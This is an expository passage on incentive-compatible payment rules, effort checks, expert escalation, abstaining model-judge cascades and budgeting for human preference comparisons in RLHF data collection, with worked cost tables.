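*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a rule that penalizes both guessing and idleness more heavily. The developer hides some questions with known answers among the rest and calculates a bonus from those alone. The bonus starts small. Each right answer multiplies it by 1/T, each skipped question leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. With T = ½, three known questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer.

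Answering a known question with confidence p multiplies the expected bonus by p/T, so annotators should answer when p is above T and skip otherwise. With two options, T must be above one half, since a random guess is right half the time.

Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule has this property if it also satisfies a weak condition they call "no free lunch": an annotator whose attempted answers to the known questions are all wrong gets no bonus. The proof starts with an annotator whose confidence is exactly T. Skipping and answering must be equally attractive to them, so the bonus f must satisfy

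$$T\,f(\text{right})+(1-T)\,f(\text{wrong})=f(\text{skipped})$$

for each known question, whatever happened on the others. Suppose an annotator gets one question wrong and skips the rest, which earns nothing. If they answer one of the skipped questions instead, the right-hand side of the equation is zero. Bonuses can't be negative, so the new bonus must be zero whether that answer is right or wrong. Repeating the argument for the other questions shows that one wrong answer always removes the whole bonus. The equation then becomes f(right) = f(skipped)/T, which is the multiplication rule.

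The alternative is to add up a separate payment for each question. These are the average bonuses under the two rules with T = 0.75, ten known questions and a maximum of 80 cents:

| Annotator's behaviour | Added payments | Double or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Skips everything | 60 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Guesses everything | 40 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Reads carefully and is right 90% of the time | 72 cents | 28 cents |

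Double or nothing raises the reward for reading instead of skipping from 12 cents to 23, and pays idle annotators far less. But it is risky for good annotators, since the careful one in the last row has a 65% chance of losing the whole bonus and may prefer to work for someone else.

An annotator who skips every question is still paid under this rule. Shah and Zhou prove that a developer can't cut this payment to zero without removing the incentive to be honest, because an annotator who is unsure about every question could then expect to earn more by guessing at one.

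They tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In nine tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription, 35 people worked under each of three formats: ordinary questions with a fixed payment per right answer, questions with a skip option, and questions with several levels of confidence. Errors among attempted answers were much less common in the last two formats, which used the multiplication rule, and total payments were similar or lower in most tasks.

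Skipping also leaves fewer answers, so Shah and Zhou compared majority votes among 3 to 11 people in the five multiple-choice tasks. The votes usually had fewer errors when people could skip, in many cases less than half as many. This is good evidence that combining a skip button with the payment rule can work for factual questions, but the experiments don't separate the two effects, since both changed together. Shah and Zhou also call the experiments preliminary, because people who meet a payment rule only briefly may not understand it or learn how to exploit it.

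### Checking annotators when no answer is wrong

Most preference comparisons have no known answer to base a bonus on. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company can tell whether an annotator is working carefully. In its model, the annotator judges a fraction q of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the others.

The usual way to check an annotator's effort is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. On pairs where careful annotators and experts each prefer the better reply 90% of the time, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 82% of pairs and one who flips coins agrees on 50%. If the preference is only 60%, the figures are 52% and 50%, so close pairs are almost useless for measuring effort. For three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked pairs per annotator.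 An annotator might produce 1,000 judgments a week, so checking a few hundred would cost a large part of what the annotations cost.

They propose repeating pairs instead. If a careful annotator changes their answer with probability δ/2, the two answers agree with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,q\,(1-\delta)$$

With δ = 0.1, agreement is 95% for an annotator who is always careful and 86% for one who is careful 80% of the time. About 110 repeated pairs would distinguish them reliably. This check needs no expert and doesn't penalize annotators for minority preferences.

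But it assumes that careful annotators are consistent on close pairs too. If their forced answers to those pairs are coin flips, δ is 1 there and repetition can't distinguish careful annotators from careless ones. An "unsure" button would let careful annotators respond consistently, but someone who pressed it on every pair would also be perfectly consistent.

A developer who allows abstention therefore also needs some clear pairs, on which nearly all earlier annotators agreed. A careful annotator should rarely abstain on these, so frequent abstentions there suggest a lack of effort. The same pairs could serve as the known questions in Shah and Zhou's rule, although they would test attention more than judgment on close comparisons.

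The shape of the bonus also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a bonus that rises in proportion to measured quality with an all-or-nothing bonus for passing a threshold. They measure the company's loss relative to observing quality perfectly. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the proportional bonus, which is the best possible rate, and to 1/√(n log n) for the all-or-nothing bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter with the proportional bonus and to slightly less than half with the all-or-nothing one.

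### Passing a comparison to someone else

The developer can also send a pair to a better annotator when the first one abstains. If a general annotator costs $1 per response, an expert costs $5, and the general annotator abstains on 18% of pairs, the average cost is $1.90 per pair, compared with $5 for using the expert throughout.

Whether the extra 90 cents is well spent depends on why the annotator abstained. An expert can help with a medical question the annotator didn't understand. But if the two replies are equally good, the expert will probably declare a tie too. Separate buttons for "about equal" and "can't judge", like the two keys Christiano and colleagues provided, would let the developer send the expert only the comparisons the annotator couldn't judge. If these are half of the abstentions, the average cost falls to $1.45. The expert should also be someone whose preferences the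 developer wants to learn, since an expert's taste in replies may differ from the annotator's.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, study a learner that can query an expert, such as a physician, or a cheaper annotator, such as a medical resident, who never abstains but is sometimes wrong. The learner trains a second classifier to predict where the two would disagree, then sends those cases to the expert and the rest to the cheaper annotator.

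When this second classifier wrongly predicts a disagreement, the developer pays for an unnecessary expert label. Wrongly predicting agreement is more serious, because the cheap annotator's errors then enter the data and bias the result, however much data the learner collects. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore keep wrong predictions of agreement rare and then minimise the number of expert queries. They also train the classifier only on cases that the main learner hasn't resolved yet, which reduces the number of expert labels needed for training.

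Let ν be the error rate of the best available classifier and ε the extra error the developer will accept. When ε is small, the number of expert labels is of order (ν/ε)², as in ordinary active learning. The multiplier is smaller, though, if the cheap annotator is reliable on many of the unresolved cases. Training the second classifier adds only a term of order ν/ε. In one example with a flat boundary and d features, the number of expert labels can fall by a factor of up to about √d, or ten for 100 features.

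The saving disappears if the cheap annotator makes most of their mistakes near the decision boundary, which is likely in preference learning because close comparisons are the hard ones. As learning proceeds, the unresolved cases gather near the boundary, so the learner ends up sending all of them to the expert. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest switching to the expert alone at that stage. If the cheap annotator abstained near the boundary, the learner would not need the second classifier but would still need the expert's answers there.

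*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing both the cases and the annotators when each case can have only one label. The method assumes that an error is more likely when the annotator is less accurate or the model is less certain about the case. It limits the worst expected error across all the labels without giving any annotator more cases than they can handle. It achieved the best or nearly the best accuracy in most of the paper's tests, including one on car warranty claims. Like Zhang and Chaudhuri's learner, it has to predict who will struggle with a case, whereas an annotator who abstains reports the difficulty directly.

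### Model judges that abstain

The cheapest first annotator is usually another model. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a small model judges each pair first and passes the pair to a larger model if its confidence is too low. If the largest model's confidence is also too low, the pair stays unjudged.

One method estimates confidence by simulating several annotators. The model is given a few examples of one person's preferences and judges the new pair, then does the same with examples from other people. Its confidence is high if the simulated people agree. This worked better than asking the model how confident it was. When asked, it greatly overestimated how often people would agree with it.

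The developer chooses a target for agreement with people, such as 80%. The method starts with a strict confidence threshold and lowers it as long as data from about 500 human-judged pairs show, with a safety margin, that the target still holds. In these experiments, the guarantee held with 90% probability.

These are the results for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models:

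| Judges | Pairs judged | Agreement with people | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, no abstention | 100% | 77.8% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 | 77.6% | 80.2% | 0.215 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 80.3% | 0.126 |

The savings of 79% and 87% come partly from leaving 22% and 32% of the pairs unjudged. Per judged pair, the relative costs are 0.28 and 0.18. These costs cover only calls to OpenAI's models, not the computing needed to run Mistral-7B and Mixtral. All of these models are now old, so the figures are better evidence for the method than for current prices.

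Better confidence estimates can cost more than they save. With a target of 85%, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised the share of judged pairs from 60.9% to 63.2%, but more than quadrupled the cost.

The pairs that the models left unjudged were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments per pair and measured the share that favoured the more popular reply. It averaged 81.5% on the unjudged pairs and 90.2% on the others. If people had chosen at random, the average would have been 75% with three judgments and 69% with five. People's answers to the pairs on which models abstain therefore still contain a signal on average, although the answers to some of those pairs may be random.

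*RLTHF* (2025) proposes a similar division of labour for training data, combining coarse initial alignment with targeted human feedback. It argues that the examples that are hard for a model judge are often the most important for adapting a model to a specialised task. They can also be the most expensive to label, because privacy rules may allow only a customer's own experts to see the data.

Confident mistakes are a bigger problem for this approach than abstentions. The publisher Manning's summary of a chapter of Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has more noise and less bias than data from models. Collecting more comparisons averages out noise but not bias. If a model always prefers longer replies and is confident in those judgments, the pairs it judged this way never reach a person. The developer can detect this bias by also sending people a random sample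 of the pairs that the model judged confidently.

### Splitting a budget between kinds of feedback

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how to split a budget between comparisons and more expensive, exact labels. Two models each predict a value, such as how polite a message is. A person can either say which prediction is closer to the true value, at a cost of 1, or provide the true value, at a cost of ρ. The true value also reveals which prediction is closer. With ρ = 5, a budget of 1,000 buys 200 true values, or 100 true values and 500 comparisons.

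The method uses an initial labelled sample to estimate which items are worth labelling and how, then chooses the mix of true values and comparisons that minimises the variance of the final estimate. Some true values are always necessary, because the estimate doesn't converge to the right answer without them. Comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. In a test on the politeness of online requests, the method was significantly more precise than simpler ways of dividing the budget. But the researchers derived error-free comparisons from human politeness scores, so the test probably overstates the value of real comparisons between close predictions.

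Developers can also make each comparison clearer by generating more replies. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study datasets in which a judge picks the best of N replies and the developer pairs it with one of the others. A larger N widens the gaps between the paired replies but leaves fewer comparisons among middling ones. They recommend a larger N when labels are the bottleneck and a smaller N when generating replies is. They count picking the best of N as one label, but a human annotator has to read all N replies to do it, so the work per label also rises with N.

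### What a comparison costs

Few prices for human comparisons are public. Lambert describes data collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. In his example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers typically discard more data from early batches than from later ones because of quality problems. If they discard a fifth of the data overall, each comparison they keep costs 25% more.

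Prices per comparison come mainly from informal sources, which disagree. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, uses an upper estimate of $0.67 per human comparison, which it attributes to research from 2024. *Ch12. Synthetic Data*, a set of notes on Lambert's book, gives $1 to $10 per human comparison in 2022 and less than one cent per item from a model in 2023 and 2024. None of these prices is current, but they suggest that human comparisons cost at least ten times as much as model judgments. The blog post puts the ratio at 11, and the notes put it at 100 to 1,000. Using a model first can therefore save a large part of the budget.

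### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

The following budget uses round prices and these assumptions:

- A human response costs $1, whether it is an answer or a tie. At $20 an hour, this pays for three minutes' work.
- Every pair has a utility gap of 1, and annotators declare ties on 18% of pairs. This means b = 0.46 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 0.25 in Davidson's. The developer knows which model is right and the value of b or ν.
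- All responses are independent.
- A model judgment costs one cent. The model passes 22.4% of pairs to people, as in the first cascade that Jung and colleagues tested, and the developer buys 500 human judgments to set its threshold.
- Management, quality checks and discarded batches cost nothing.

Collecting 100,000 human responses costs $100,000 in every format, but they don't provide the same information. The table shows what it costs to learn as much about the utility gaps as 100,000 forced answers would reveal if they were weak signals:

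| Format | Rao–Kupper annotators | Davidson annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, weak signal | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Forced choice, coin flips instead of ties | $106,000 | $147,000 |
| Ties allowed and dropped | $97,000 | $122,000 |
| Ties allowed and modelled | $80,000 | $116,000 |

If annotators would answer at random when forced to choose, allowing ties saves money under both models, and modelling the ties saves more than dropping them. If their forced answers would be weakly informative, allowing ties saves up to 20% for Rao–Kupper annotators but raises the cost by at least 16% for Davidson annotators, whose remaining answers are no more reliable than before. The cost of dropping ties is calculated for a developer who corrects for the inflated gaps in the remaining answers. Without this correction, the gap for Rao–Kupper annotators would be 1.21 instead of 1.

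These differences are modest because a pair with a gap of 1 isn't very close. They are larger for a learner that selects close pairs. For equally good replies and an annotator with b = 2, matching 100,000 weak-signal answers would cost about $135,000 with ties allowed and $570,000 with forced coin flips.

Escalation costs much less. The model's judgments cost $1,000, human judgments on the 22,400 pairs it escalates cost $22,400, and the 500 judgments used to set the threshold cost $500, which adds up to $23,900. Escalation would remain cheaper than 100,000 human answers unless human judgments on the harder pairs cost more than about $4.40 each. If a model judgment cost ten cents instead of one, the total would be $32,900.

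This figure doesn't belong in the same table, because the model's labels aren't equivalent to human ones. At 80.2% agreement, about 15,400 of the 77,600 model labels would differ from people's choices. Some of those differences are noise in the human answers, but others reflect biases that the trained model could learn. For another $2,000, people could judge a random 2,000 of these pairs. This would measure the disagreement rate to within about two percentage points and show whether the disagreements are concentrated on particular topics or styles.
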